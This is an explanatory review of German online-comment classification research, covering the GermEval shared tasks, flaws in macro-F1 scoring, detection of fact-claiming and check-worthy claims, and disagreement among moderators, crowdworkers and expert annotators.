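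Two teams added training data from other sources, with different results. Gawron and Schmidt added the offensive tweets from 2018 and 2019, and their results got worse. Calizzano and colleagues trained multilingual models on 12 hate speech and toxicity datasets in nine languages before training them on the GermEval comments. This raised the score of one model, XLM-RoBERTa, from 64.1 to 67.9. Adding 2,044 Facebook comments labelled by another of their models raised it to 69.0.

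The order of training could explain the difference. A model trained on mixed datasets learns from two different definitions of the label throughout, whereas a model trained on the borrowed data first finishes with the definition that the organisers use in the test. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different models.

### No clear winner

Risch and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best. The teams used similar techniques but got quite different results, which the organisers attributed to the many settings involved, such as how strongly each batch of comments changes the model and how long training lasts.

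When Tran and Kruschwitz fine-tuned the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa on the German comments with standard settings, it never flagged anything and scored 38.62, the same as the baseline. Calizzano and colleagues searched for good settings and got 64.1 from the same version on the same task. Gawron and Schmidt found that a single model's scores varied during training about as much as scores varied between models.

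The run that won the toxic-comment task contained a software error, which Bornheim and colleagues discovered after the deadline. Correcting it lowered the run's toxic score from 71.8 to 71.7 but raised its engaging score from 65.8 to 69.7. Differences of a few tenths between teams therefore mean very little. The test set is also small enough, at 350 toxic comments and 594 others, to give the winner's average recall a standard error of about 1.5 points.

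The label being predicted seems to have mattered more than most of the teams' choices. Gawron and Schmidt note that GELECTRA had reached a macro-F1 of about 80 on the offensive tweets from 2018, about ten points higher than on the toxic comments. They had expected factual claims to be the hardest of the three categories, but these were the easiest.

### What a score of 71.75 hides

The baseline of 38.62 makes the results look better than they are. It is the score of a program that never flags anything, which has an average recall of 50% (100% for acceptable comments and 0% for toxic ones) and an average precision of 31.46%, because its precision for toxic comments counts as zero. A program that has learned nothing and flags comments at random scores about 50, however many it flags, because its average precision and average recall are both about 50%. A few runs scored only five to eight points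 above 50.

The official formula also conceals what kind of mistakes a system makes, because it averages precision and recall over the two classes before combining them. The more transparent alternative is to calculate an F1 score for each class and take the mean:

$$ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2P_1R_1}{P_1+R_1}+\frac{2P_2R_2}{P_2+R_2}\right)$$

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the GermEval version is never lower than the alternative and can be up to 50 points higher. The two agree only when precision equals recall within each class. The scores diverge when a classifier makes mostly one kind of error, because high precision for one class can then make up for low precision in the other. In an extreme example, a classifier that gets 100 items right in each class and makes 10,000 errors, all of the same kind, scores 50.5 with the GermEval formula and 2.0 with the alternative.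 Opitz and Burst recommend the alternative. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the GermEval version cannot be broken down into a contribution from each class.

The winning toxic run shows why this matters. Risch and colleagues published its average precision (73.10), average recall (70.44) and macro-F1 (71.75), but not how many toxic comments it found. Bornheim and colleagues give no scores by class either. One can try to reconstruct the counts, and two very different classifiers turn out to fit almost equally well:

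| | Cautious classifier | Over-eager classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments found | 192 of 350 | 338 of 350 |
| Acceptable comments wrongly flagged | 83 of 594 | 331 of 594 |
| Precision for the toxic class | 69.8% | 50.5% |
| Recall for the toxic class | 54.9% | 96.6% |
| False positive rate | 14.0% | 55.7% |
| Average precision | 73.10 | 73.08 |
| Average recall | 70.44 | 70.42 |
| Macro-F1, GermEval formula | 71.75 | 71.73 |
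| Macro-F1, mean of class scores | 71.2 | 63.4 |

These counts were calculated from the published averages, and neither the organisers nor the team has confirmed them. Only the cautious classifier matches all three averages to two decimal places, so it is almost certainly the real one. The error counts that Gémes and Recski published for their own system follow the same pattern. It found 161 toxic comments and raised 77 false alarms.

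A classifier that flags comments too readily would catch nearly all toxic comments but also flag more than half of the acceptable ones. The winning classifier flagged fewer comments, but it missed 158 of the 350 toxic ones, and three in ten of its flags were wrong. Moderators could not tell from the score of 71.75 which kind of classifier they were getting.

The formula could also change the ranking. For engaging comments, the averages for Gémes and Recski's system imply that it found 43 of 253, with 11 false alarms. Another team's system, UR@NLP, found about 125, with 141 false alarms. Gémes and Recski ranked higher on the official score, with 66.34 to UR@NLP's 64.28, but the mean of the class scores would put UR@NLP ahead, with about 64 to their 57. A newsroom looking for good comments to display might still prefer the system whose selections are usually right, but it would need the separate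 figures to choose.

By the same calculation, the winning run for engaging comments found 121 of the 253, or 48%, and raised 77 false alarms.

The comments that Gémes and Recski's BERT model missed suggest why recall is so low. One was "Geht's noch?", an idiom that means something like "Are you crazy?" but contains no rude word. Another claimed that Germans had always been naive. To recognise this as uncivil, a classifier has to connect a nationality with a negative trait, although "Germans" and "naive" are harmless on their own. Missed toxic comments made up more than 70% of their system's errors.

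### Candy speech

German researchers returned to positive comments in 2025, with a GermEval task on "candy speech", or "Flausch" in German. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection* (Clausen, Scheffler and Wiegand, 2025) defines it as the expression of positive attitudes towards people or their work, meant to encourage or support them. Candy speech differs from engaging comments, which can include a well-reasoned objection to a pension policy that isn't candy speech. "Ihr macht echt tolle videos!" ("You make really great videos!") is candy speech but contains no argument.

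The dataset has 46,286 comments on 16 YouTube videos, from a collection of comments that mostly young German speakers wrote between 2008 and 2018. About 31% contain candy speech. The test comments come from videos not in the training data.

The best system found 85.7% of the comments with candy speech, and 92.7% of its flags were right, which gives an F1 score of 89.06. This score covers only the positive class, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 scores from 2021. The 2021 winners' positive-class F1 scores, calculated from the reconstructed counts, are about 61 for toxic comments and 54 for engaging ones.

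The gap is still large, and several differences between the tasks probably contribute to it. The 2025 teams had more than eleven times as many training comments. Candy speech was also more common in their test data, at 41%, than toxic comments were in the earlier test data, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. Most candy speech is also explicit. The annotators marked only 1.2% of the expressions as implicit, whereas sarcasm was the most common feature of the toxic comments. When the teams had to find the exact words that expressed support and sort them into ten types, such as compliments and gratitude, the best score was only 63.07.

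Clausen and colleagues again found no clearly best approach for deciding whether a comment contained candy speech. The teams tried about 50 language models, and most teams fine-tuned a transformer, as in 2021.

*AIxcellent Vibes at GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection* (Thelen, Blaneck and colleagues, 2025) describes one technique that seems to have helped the winning team. They trained a model to mark the supportive words in a comment, and counted the comment as candy speech if the model marked anything. In tests on the training data, GBERT scored 90.3 this way, compared with 88.7 when it learned only a yes or no for each comment. Switching to the large version of XLM-RoBERTa raised the score to 91.3. Thelen and colleagues suspect that labels for individual words give the model more to learn from. Researchers would have to annotate the 2021 comments again to try this on them.

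## Can a classifier find the comments that need fact-checking?

Classifiers can find most of the German comments that contain a factual claim, but there is little evidence that they can pick out the few worth fact-checking. The best system in GermEval 2021 reached a macro-F1 of 76.26 for fact-claiming comments, the highest score in any of the three tasks. The label covers comments that assert something checkable or cite outside evidence, whether or not the claim is true, new, important or harmful. The invented comment "Die Sendung hat gestern 75 Minuten gedauert" ("Yesterday's programme lasted 75 minutes") would get the same label as a false claim about vaccine deaths.

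### A third of all comments

The annotators found factual claims in 314 of the 944 test comments, or 33%. If a fact-checking desk received 10,000 comments a day with the same share of claims, even a perfect classifier would pass on about 3,300 of them. If a fact-checker needed one minute to read each comment and decide whether to check it, that step alone would take 55 hours, a full day's work for seven people.

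Real classifiers also miss claims and raise false alarms. The table compares four systems, including one that Panda and Levitan (2021) describe in *HunterSpeechLab at GermEval 2021*. Panda and Levitan published their error counts, and Gémes and Recski published percentages for each class. The counts in the first two rows are the only ones that reproduce the averages in the official results.

| System | Macro-F1 | Fact-claiming comments found, of 314 | False alarms, of 630 | Flags per 10,000 comments | Missed per 10,000 comments |
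|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornheim and colleagues | 76.26 | 251 | 156 | 4,310 | 670 |
| Tran and Kruschwitz | 76.02 | 188 | 68 | 2,710 | 1,330 |
| Panda and Levitan | 71.50 | 171 | 87 | 2,730 | 1,510 |
| Gémes and Recski, cautious version | 68.80 | 59 | 4 | 670 | 2,700 |

The winning system, by Bornheim and colleagues, scored only 0.24 points higher than the runner-up, by Tran and Kruschwitz, but it would send the desk about 1,600 more comments a day and miss half as many claims. If the systems were ranked by the mean of their class scores, Tran and Kruschwitz would come first with 75.6, ahead of Bornheim and colleagues with 75.4.

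The cautious system by Gémes and Recski found 18.8% of the fact-claiming comments, and 93.7% of the comments it flagged did contain a claim. Its average precision of 82.35 was the highest in the task. Its average recall was much higher than 18.8%, at 59.08, because the average also includes recall on comments without a claim, 99.4% of which the system correctly left unflagged.

Gémes and Recski got this result mainly by training a BERT model for only one pass through the data, after which its precision on held-back comments was highest. A second version, trained for five passes, found 223 fact-claiming comments but raised 158 false alarms. They also added a rule that flags any comment containing a link and some other text. By itself, the rule found 18 fact-claiming comments and raised two false alarms, but the one-pass model had already flagged 17 of the 18.

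A fact-checking team that can check only a few claims a day might prefer the cautious version because it wastes little of their time. But that version flags the comments that most obviously contain a claim, which may not be the ones that matter most.

Newer models have not clearly improved on the 2021 results. Leitner and Rehm fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, and report a macro-F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.53 when the model was given only written instructions. They don't say which macro-F1 formula they used. If they averaged the class scores, the 2021 result to compare with is 0.756, not 0.7626. Either way, the difference is about the size of the sampling error on a test set this small. Leitner and Rehm also warn that the test comments may have been in the language models' original training data.

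### Do assertions have a recognisable form?

The scores may be higher because factual claims look alike even when their subjects differ. They are usually statements rather than questions and often include a number, a name or a link, while insults can take almost any form. Gawron and Schmidt had expected factual claims to be hard to detect because they can be about anything.

Schaefer and Stede ran an experiment that partly tests this idea. They trained one classifier on 12 simple measurements of each comment, such as its length and its share of commas, question marks, modal verbs and first-person pronouns. A second classifier used the individual words, and a third was a fine-tuned BERT model. They tested all three on held-back comments from 2019 and then on the official test comments, which were about new topics.

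| What the classifier used | Macro-F1, 2019 comments | Macro-F1, official test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple measurements | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| Individual words | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 79.0 | 73.6 |

The simple measurements were nearly as useful on new topics as on familiar ones, while the other two classifiers lost more than five points. Random flagging would score about 50, and the measurements account for most of BERT's improvement over that score on the official test. These results are good evidence that a comment's form helps a classifier judge whether it needs fact-checking.

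This result is weaker evidence that form makes this task easier than the others. The same kind of measurements scored 67.0 for engaging comments, only about two points less, and Schaefer and Stede did not try them on toxic ones. Length may also explain much of the score. A long comment has more sentences, and one checkable sentence is enough for the label, so a classifier could do fairly well by flagging long comments without recognising assertions.

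Schaefer and Stede suggest that fact-claiming comments were easier to classify than engaging ones because the numbers of comments with and without the fact-claiming label were closer. That cannot explain the low scores for toxic comments, which were even more common than fact-claiming ones in the test data.

### Where the form misleads

*AIT FHSTP at GermEval 2021* (Böck, Liakhovets and colleagues, 2021) compared three fine-tuned transformers. GottBERT, which was trained only on German text, scored highest at 74.62. All three models classified the same 560 test comments correctly and the same 107 incorrectly.

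One comment that all three wrongly flagged predicts that Biden will win, the coronavirus will go away, America will get rich, everyone will find work and the world will be beautiful. Every part is phrased as an assertion, but nobody could have checked these predictions in autumn 2020, and the writer was probably being sarcastic.

All three models missed a comment saying "Bei allem Sportarten sind wieder Zuschauer erlaubt" ("Spectators are allowed again at all sports"), although anyone could have checked this against the rules in force. The comment begins by telling people to stop picking on football, which may have made it look like an opinion.

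Claims often appear inside opinions. Another comment in the test data begins "ich glaube" ("I think") and accuses someone of misjudging the situation, then says that Germany is staying out because its last intervention in Ukraine has not been sorted out yet. The annotators and all three models labelled the comment fact-claiming. A keyword rule that treated "ich glaube" as a sign of opinion would have missed it.

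When a comment repeats hearsay, it is unclear which claim to check. Risch and colleagues give the example of a comment saying that children catch the coronavirus less often than their parents. The commenter attributes this to Winfried Kretschmann, premier of Baden-Württemberg, who was citing interim results from three university hospitals. A fact-checker could ask whether Kretschmann said this, whether the hospitals found it, or whether it is true of children in general. The answers may differ, but one label covers all three questions.

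Rhetorical questions can suggest something that the writer never states. One test comment reads "pandemie? 97% der deutschen sind weder infiziert, noch krank!" ("pandemic? 97% of Germans are neither infected nor ill!"). A fact-checker can check the percentage, but the question suggests something more important, that there is no pandemic, and this would not follow even if the percentage were correct. Another writer asks what was so bad about the last four years, says that the world stays peaceful under Trump, and predicts war if Biden wins. At the time, a fact-checker could have checked only the claim about peace under Trump. A yes-or-no label for the whole comment does not show which part to check.

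### From factual claims to check-worthy ones

Fact-checkers need a narrower category than fact-claiming comments, usually called check-worthy claims. ClaimBuster, a dataset of sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016, separates three classes. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, use the same classes for claims from an English-language white supremacist forum:

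- **Non-factual statements** are opinions, wishes, personal declarations and rhetorical questions.
- **Unimportant factual statements** are checkable but of little public interest, such as an anecdote about a holiday.
- **Check-worthy factual statements** are checkable and could affect the public, such as a statistic about where abortion clinics are.

In ClaimBuster, according to Böck and colleagues, 10.5% of the sentences are unimportant factual statements and 23.9% are check-worthy. The total of 34% is almost the same as the share of fact-claiming comments in the German data. If the same proportion of the German claims were check-worthy, the desk with 10,000 comments a day would still have about 2,300 to check. The real number is probably much lower, since the claims of presidential candidates, like those in ClaimBuster, usually matter more than those of viewers on Facebook.

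Treating the two categories as the same can damage a classifier. Böck and colleagues added ClaimBuster sentences, in English and in machine translation, to the training data for one of their models. They labeled the unimportant factual statements as containing no claim, but these statements do contain one by the GermEval definition, so the model learned from some wrongly labeled examples. It scored 72.84, lower than GottBERT without the extra data, but the models differ in other ways too, so the labels may not be the reason.

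CheckThat!, an annual series of competitions in fact-checking technology, has provided much of the data on check-worthiness. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) defines check-worthiness as whether people should spend effort on checking a claim. Check-worthiness depends on more than the claim's wording. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it has implications for policy, health or safety, is controversial, could change opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. It excludes trivial claims and common knowledge, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun.

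People and models agree only moderately when they apply such criteria. Ocampo and colleagues compared 12 language models with an expert annotator, and the best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 on the three classes. When they merged the two classes that need no checking, kappa rose to 0.48, which they describe as similar to the agreement between human annotators in the 2021 CheckThat! competition.

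Hyben and colleagues report much better results for German. Their dataset covers 16 languages and has about 8,000 German texts, half of them check-worthy. Fine-tuned transformers classified 96 to 98% of the texts correctly in German, French and Portuguese. Across all languages, the two best transformers reached 92%, compared with 79% for the best of 15 large language models given only instructions.

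The German figure probably overstates how well these models would do on real comments. The source collections had no German examples of claims *not* worth checking, so Hyben and colleagues added machine translations of informal English texts and sentences from Wikipedia. Many of the check-worthy examples came instead from fact-checkers' articles and the posts they had examined. A model could therefore score well by recognising translated or encyclopaedic German. The collections also lacked such examples in French and Portuguese. They did include thousands of informal Arabic texts not worth checking, and accuracy was lowest for Arabic, at 80 to 81%. Hyben and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how languages express claims, but the way they built the dataset could also explain it.

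Even with this help, the models had trouble with the kinds of text common in comment sections. The two best transformers were about 97% accurate on formal texts but 87 to 88% accurate on informal ones. They tended to miss implicit or sarcastic claims and to flag trivial facts in formal texts.

No dataset yet shows how well a classifier can find check-worthy claims among ordinary German comments. The 2026 CheckThat! competition had no task on check-worthiness, and its only German task was to find the scientific study that a social media post mentions without linking to it.

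### What has to happen after the flag

A desk would first have to rank the flagged comments. Sorting them by the classifier's score doesn't work if the classifier was trained on the GermEval label, because the score estimates how likely a comment is to contain a claim, not how much the claim matters. The comment about the length of the programme could easily rank first. A model trained or instructed to recognise check-worthy claims would give a more useful order. Ocampo and colleagues cite Majer and Šnajder (2024), where language models' confidence scores ranked such claims reliably if the scores were well calibrated. The desk would also want to know how many people had seen, shared or repeated a claim, which it can't learn from the text of a single comment.

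The next step is to look for earlier fact-checks. Struß and colleagues put this right after deciding whether a claim is worth checking, because people keep repeating disproved claims in new words. Matching saves the most work when many comments repeat the same rumour, since one check can answer all of them. But a person needs to confirm the match, because the claim that spectators are allowed at all sports could be true one month and false the next, and a small change in wording can make a false claim true.

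If nobody has checked the claim before, the fact-checker has to find evidence. The original source is often the best place to start, particularly for a false claim that no one has refuted. Comments like the one about Kretschmann mention a study without linking to it. For the 2026 competition, the organisers planned to pair about 1,500 German posts with the studies they refer to.

The verdict also requires human judgement, because a correct fact can support a false conclusion. Ocampo and colleagues point out that hateful messages sometimes use true information misleadingly. Marking the 97% in the pandemic comment as correct or incorrect would not address the comment's main suggestion.

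### A flag is not a warning

The flag would do harm if a site showed it to readers as a sign that a comment might be false. The winning system flagged 407 of the 944 test comments (43%), but the annotators had found no factual claim in 156 of those. The other 251 contained claims that nobody had checked for truth. The warnings would therefore not help readers tell which comments to doubt.

The warnings would also appear on many comments that a newsroom wants to encourage. Comments that cite outside evidence get both the engaging and the fact-claiming label, so a reader who links to official statistics would be more likely to get a warning than one who gives no source. A false rumour phrased as a question could escape the warning, and readers might then assume that someone had checked it.

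A neutral label such as "contains a factual claim" would be accurate more often, but readers would learn little from it that they couldn't see for themselves. The flag is more useful inside the newsroom, where staff can know that nobody has checked the claim yet.

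## Do moderators, readers and trained annotators agree?

Moderators and lay readers agree on only a small share of the comments that either group would remove. Assenmacher and colleagues compared them on 85,000 comments from the Rheinische Post. Of the 10,141 comments that the moderators or a majority of five crowdworkers rejected, both groups rejected only 1,516. Trained annotators with shared guidelines agree more often, but they still disagree on many labels.

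### One newspaper, two sets of verdicts

RP-Mod contains the decisions the moderators made at work between November 2018 and June 2020. It includes all 7,141 blocked comments of up to 500 characters and 77,859 drawn at random from the published ones. Blocked comments are therefore more common in the data (8.4%) than in the forum.

For RP-Crowd, 603 paid online workers judged the same comments, with five workers assigned to each comment. Before starting, workers had to get 15 of 20 test comments right, and none could judge more than 1,000. A worker first decided whether the comment was publishable. If it wasn't, the worker chose one or more reasons from a list: sexism, racism, threats, insults, profanity, advertising and complaints about moderation.

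Individually, the crowdworkers were slightly stricter than the moderators. They voted to reject in 46,589 of 425,000 cases, or 11.0%. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, cites earlier research in which amateurs similarly called texts toxic more readily than experts did. But the crowdworkers' rejections were spread over many comments, so the number of comments they rejected as a group depends on how many votes a rejection requires.

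| Votes required, out of five | Comments rejected by the crowd | Also rejected by moderators | Share of the moderators' 7,141 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,833 | 4,634 (16%) | 65% |
| 2 | 11,193 | 2,808 (25%) | 39% |
| 3 | 4,516 | 1,516 (34%) | 21% |
| 4 | 1,628 | 686 (42%) | 10% |
| 5 | 419 | 211 (50%) | 3% |

The crowd rejected more comments than the moderators when one or two votes were enough to reject a comment, but fewer when a majority was required. The two groups disagreed even when the workers were unanimous. Moderators had published 208 of the 419 comments that all five workers rejected, and had blocked 2,507 that no worker rejected. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that moderators may use knowledge the crowd lacks, such as which accounts need watching.

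The alpha of 0.19 measures agreement only among the crowdworkers. Two workers judging the same comment gave the same answer 84% of the time, as calculated from the vote counts. They would have agreed 80% of the time by chance, because they rejected so few comments.

Requiring more votes to reject a comment makes the rejections more reliable but leaves fewer of them for the classifier to learn from. Requiring all five votes gives perfect agreement on the rejected comments, but only because it selects the comments on which the workers agreed. It would also label as acceptable another 1,209 comments that four of the five workers rejected. A researcher could leave these out, but the classifier would then not be trained on the borderline cases where moderators most need help.

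Assenmacher and colleagues trained GBERT on three versions of the labels and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen rejected comment above a randomly chosen accepted one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It was 0.889 with a threshold of two crowd votes, 0.914 with three, and 0.791 with the moderators' decisions. The researchers warn against comparing these scores directly, since each model had its own test data. They suspect that the crowd's rejections contain more obvious abuse.

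### Experts with a shared rulebook

HOCON34k is a corpus of 34,223 comments from German newspapers, including the TZ and the Frankfurter Rundschau. According to *Digital Guardians*, 29 people, including professional moderators, researchers and IT specialists, labelled 15.3% of the comments as hate speech. The label follows the newspapers' codes of conduct and covers insults, vulgar language and threats as well as attacks on groups.

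For a curated part of the corpus, 12 experts worked under a lead moderator and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. This measure extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of annotator pairs that gave a comment the same label, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. If annotators call about a fifth of comments hate speech, as in the test data, chance agreement is 67%. A kappa of 0.61 then means that pairs agreed about 87% of the time.

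That is only three points higher than the agreement among the Rheinische Post's crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.19. The coefficients are so far apart partly because the crowdworkers rejected fewer comments, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Differences in alpha or kappa between datasets therefore partly reflect how common the labels are.

Some of the curated labels needed correction. Four annotators who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 of the 1,592 test comments, and each disagreed with the existing labels on 16 to 26 of them. All four agreed with one another on 51 comments, and in five cases all four thought the existing label was wrong. The researchers projected that 78 to 96 test labels were wrong. That range is too narrow, because five cases in a sample of 91 are compatible with about 35 to 180 wrong labels in the test set at the 90% confidence level they used.

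They then used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to select labels for a larger review. The model classified every test comment three times, and its majority answer differed from the existing label on 314 comments. Three annotators relabelled these comments independently, and their majority decision became the new label. One comment lacked an annotation and was removed from the dataset. The review changed 201 of the remaining 313 labels, 137 to hate speech and 64 away from it. The share of hate speech in the test data rose from 20.7% to 25.2%.

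This review favours GPT-4o, as the researchers acknowledge. Every change made a label match the model's answer, so the number of mismatches fell from 314 to 112 without the model improving. Nobody rechecked the 1,278 labels that already matched, so any mistakes GPT-4o shared with the first annotators remain. Mixing some of those labels into the review would have shown how common such mistakes were.

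The new labels are not beyond dispute either. The three annotators split two to one on 158 of the 313 comments.

### Slips and missing context

Some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a paper describing a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed the comments they had labelled differently. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted differing answers as agreement when both could be right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

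A second cause is that annotators cannot see what a comment refers to. The four annotators who rechecked the 91 newspaper comments disagreed on when they needed more context. Two needed it for about 20 comments, the other two for more than 40. One comment in the corpus reads "Wir werden nur verar", a cut-off way of saying "We're just being taken for fools". It was labelled hate speech, with a note that the context was insufficient. Without the thread, a reader cannot tell who "we" are or who is supposedly fooling them.

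Annotators need to see the conversation around a comment, because asking more people to judge it in isolation would only collect more guesses. In *HICC*, Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues (2025) showed annotators the threads around German comments on X, formerly Twitter. In one thread, a post cited research that wider roads attract more traffic, and a reply called the Greens brainless. The next comment read, in translation, "A green study?" The annotator, who had read the thread, labelled it toxic. Three language models classified it as harmless in isolation and as toxic when given the thread.

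Across the dataset, including the thread raised the models' recall from 88–89% to 90–93%. Among the comments that moderation software had scored as least toxic, the gain reached 19 percentage points. HICC has too few harmless comments to show whether including the thread also caused more false alarms.

Context can also make a comment seem less toxic. Schmid and colleagues cite research by Xenos and colleagues in which about a third of the comments that seemed toxic in isolation were judged neutral once annotators saw the comment above.

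### Vague rules

Annotators who see the full thread may still disagree because the rule leaves too much open. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) found that giving people a definition did little on its own to improve agreement. They asked 56 people about 20 German tweets from the refugee crisis. A randomly chosen group of 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above each tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech.

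Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the two groups and the three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. They also gave nearly the same answers to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?", presumably because they had just read a rule about what Twitter bans.

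A more promising remedy is to split the concept into features that people can recognise. For *Modularized Hate Speech Annotation*, Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues trained five students to label more than 9,000 German comments on refugees and migration without asking them directly about hate speech. The students first marked each negative judgement of a person or group. They then noted whether it generalised about the group, suggested violence or dehumanised its target, among other features. The researchers counted any judgement with at least one of these three features as hate speech, which gave 1,191 cases. Someone with a narrower definition can use the same labels to recount the cases.

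Some evidence suggests that narrower labels improve agreement. *GMHP7k* (Glasebach, Keller and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers labelling 7,061 German social media posts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for hate speech in general and 0.83 for misogynistic hate speech. The seven concrete features behind the toxic label in GermEval 2021 also had high alphas. But a precise rule can target the wrong thing, since annotators can agree perfectly on whether a comment has two words in capitals and still disagree about whether it does any harm.

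### Different values

People can also read the same words and understand the rule but apply different standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for this in HateXplain, an English dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three workers found the post objectionable but only some called it hateful. When two workers chose different labels for such a post, their highlighted words usually overlapped substantially, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disagreements, although the overlap does not show why the workers' standards differed.

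Other studies link the differences to people's attitudes and identities. According to *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), annotators with stronger right-wing authoritarian traits were more likely to label texts as sexist, while those who favoured social hierarchies or held "neosexist" attitudes were less likely to do so. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study of English news comments in which African American and LGBTQ annotators perceived more toxicity than a control group. In the Rheinische Post study, older workers rejected more comments, but men and women did not differ significantly.

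Showing annotators more of the thread and giving them sharper definitions will not remove these differences. Forum operators have to decide whose judgement a classifier should learn, because otherwise it will learn the judgement of whoever is chosen to label the data.

### Majority labels or everyone's judgement

Researchers usually handle disagreement between annotators by keeping the majority label and discarding the rest. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single correct answer and treats every other answer as noise. GermEval 2024 tested the alternative of keeping all the labels on GerMS-AT, a dataset of 7,984 comments from Der Standard labelled for sexism and misogyny.

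Gross, Petrak and colleagues (2024), in *GermEval2024 Shared Task*, describe ten annotators, seven of them experienced forum moderators. Most comments received five labels. The annotators used detailed criteria to decide whether a comment was sexist. They gave comments without sexism a 0 and rated the severity of the others from 1 to 4 by asking themselves "How uncomfortable do I feel reading this comment?" Agreement (alpha) was 0.59 on whether a comment was sexist and 0.64 on the full scale.

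Only a small part of the sexist comments in the data contain strong language, according to *GerMS-AT Dataset* (2024), the description by OFAI, the Austrian institute that released them. One sexist comment says, despite the tragedy and seriousness of the occasion, "wir haben schon a fesche Justizministerin" ("we do have a good-looking justice minister"). *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in Austrian dialect that all ten annotators labelled, and their labels varied.

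In the first task, teams had to predict five labels derived from the annotators' answers. Suppose five people rate a comment 0, 0, 2, 2 and 3:

| Label to predict | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Did a majority find the comment sexist? | Yes |
| Did at least one annotator? | Yes |
| Did all annotators? | No |
| Which severity did the majority choose? | 0, 2 or 3, since there is no majority |
| Did the annotators disagree about whether it was sexist? | Yes |

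In the second task, teams predicted how the annotators' ratings were distributed, for example that 40% found a comment unobjectionable, 40% rated it 2 and 20% rated it 3. The organisers scored the distance between the predicted and actual shares, with 0 for a perfect match.

Systems ranked differently in the two tasks. The team ficode came second in the first task, with an average macro-F1 of 0.641 against the winner's 0.642, but in the second task it finished behind two teams it had beaten in the first. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), rankings differed much more in a 2023 competition on English and Spanish tweets, where the best team on yes-or-no answers ranked 14th to 16th on predicting how annotators' answers were distributed.

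It is less clear whether individual judgements improve a classifier. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain with majority labels, with the shares of annotators choosing each label, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The first two models were right on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. The third was right on 83% of undisputed posts and 55% of disputed ones, which widened the gap. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* found that keeping the full range of perspectives lowered performance in all its experiments.

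The HateXplain result is a weak argument against individual labels, however, because the researchers still scored the models against the majority label. When three annotators split two to one, this standard counts the minority annotator as wrong, so a model that represents the minority better may well score lower. The model with separate outputs was also less confident when it made mistakes. When it was wrong about whether a disputed post was hateful or merely offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. A moderation system could use low confidence to send such posts to a person.

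*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping annotators who tend to agree and training a model for each group. For hate speech, the combined models beat a model trained on majority labels in 9 of 13 languages, which were mostly African and did not include German. The median gain was about three points of macro-F1, but results ranged from a loss of 12 points in Hausa to a gain of 62 in Zulu, where the majority model had failed almost completely.

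Whether to use a majority label or the individual judgements depends on the purpose. A moderator applying a house rule has to reach one decision, and the majority view of trained colleagues is a reasonable guide. If the newsroom wants to know whether a comment might drive women out of a discussion, knowing that two in five people found it sexist is useful, and a majority label would hide that. Datasets should keep the individual judgements in either case, because researchers can calculate a majority from them later but can't recover them from single labels like those released for GermEval 2021.

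### How high can a score go?

The reliability of human labels is not strictly an upper bound on a system's expected performance, although Ross and colleagues state that it is. Their claim is a common form of the argument that, if people agree this little, it may seem unreasonable to expect high scores from a classifier.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a simulation of two annotators who followed the same rule but made random errors in applying it. Each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and a simple model learned from both halves. On new examples, the annotators' labels matched each other with an average F1 score of 0.58, while the model's labels matched theirs with 0.67. The random errors largely cancelled out in training, so the model learned the shared rule and applied it consistently. The paper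 also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring higher than the agreement between their annotators.

Scores on the Rheinische Post comments depend heavily on whether predictions are compared with individual crowdworkers' votes or with the majority vote. If one worker's votes are used to predict another's, the F1 score for rejected comments is about 0.29. A program that always gave the majority verdict would score about 0.45 against individual workers and a perfect 1 against the majority labels. The 0.45 is somewhat inflated because each worker's vote counted towards the majority. This is how GBERT could reach an AUROC of 0.914 on the majority labels although the workers' alpha was only 0.19.

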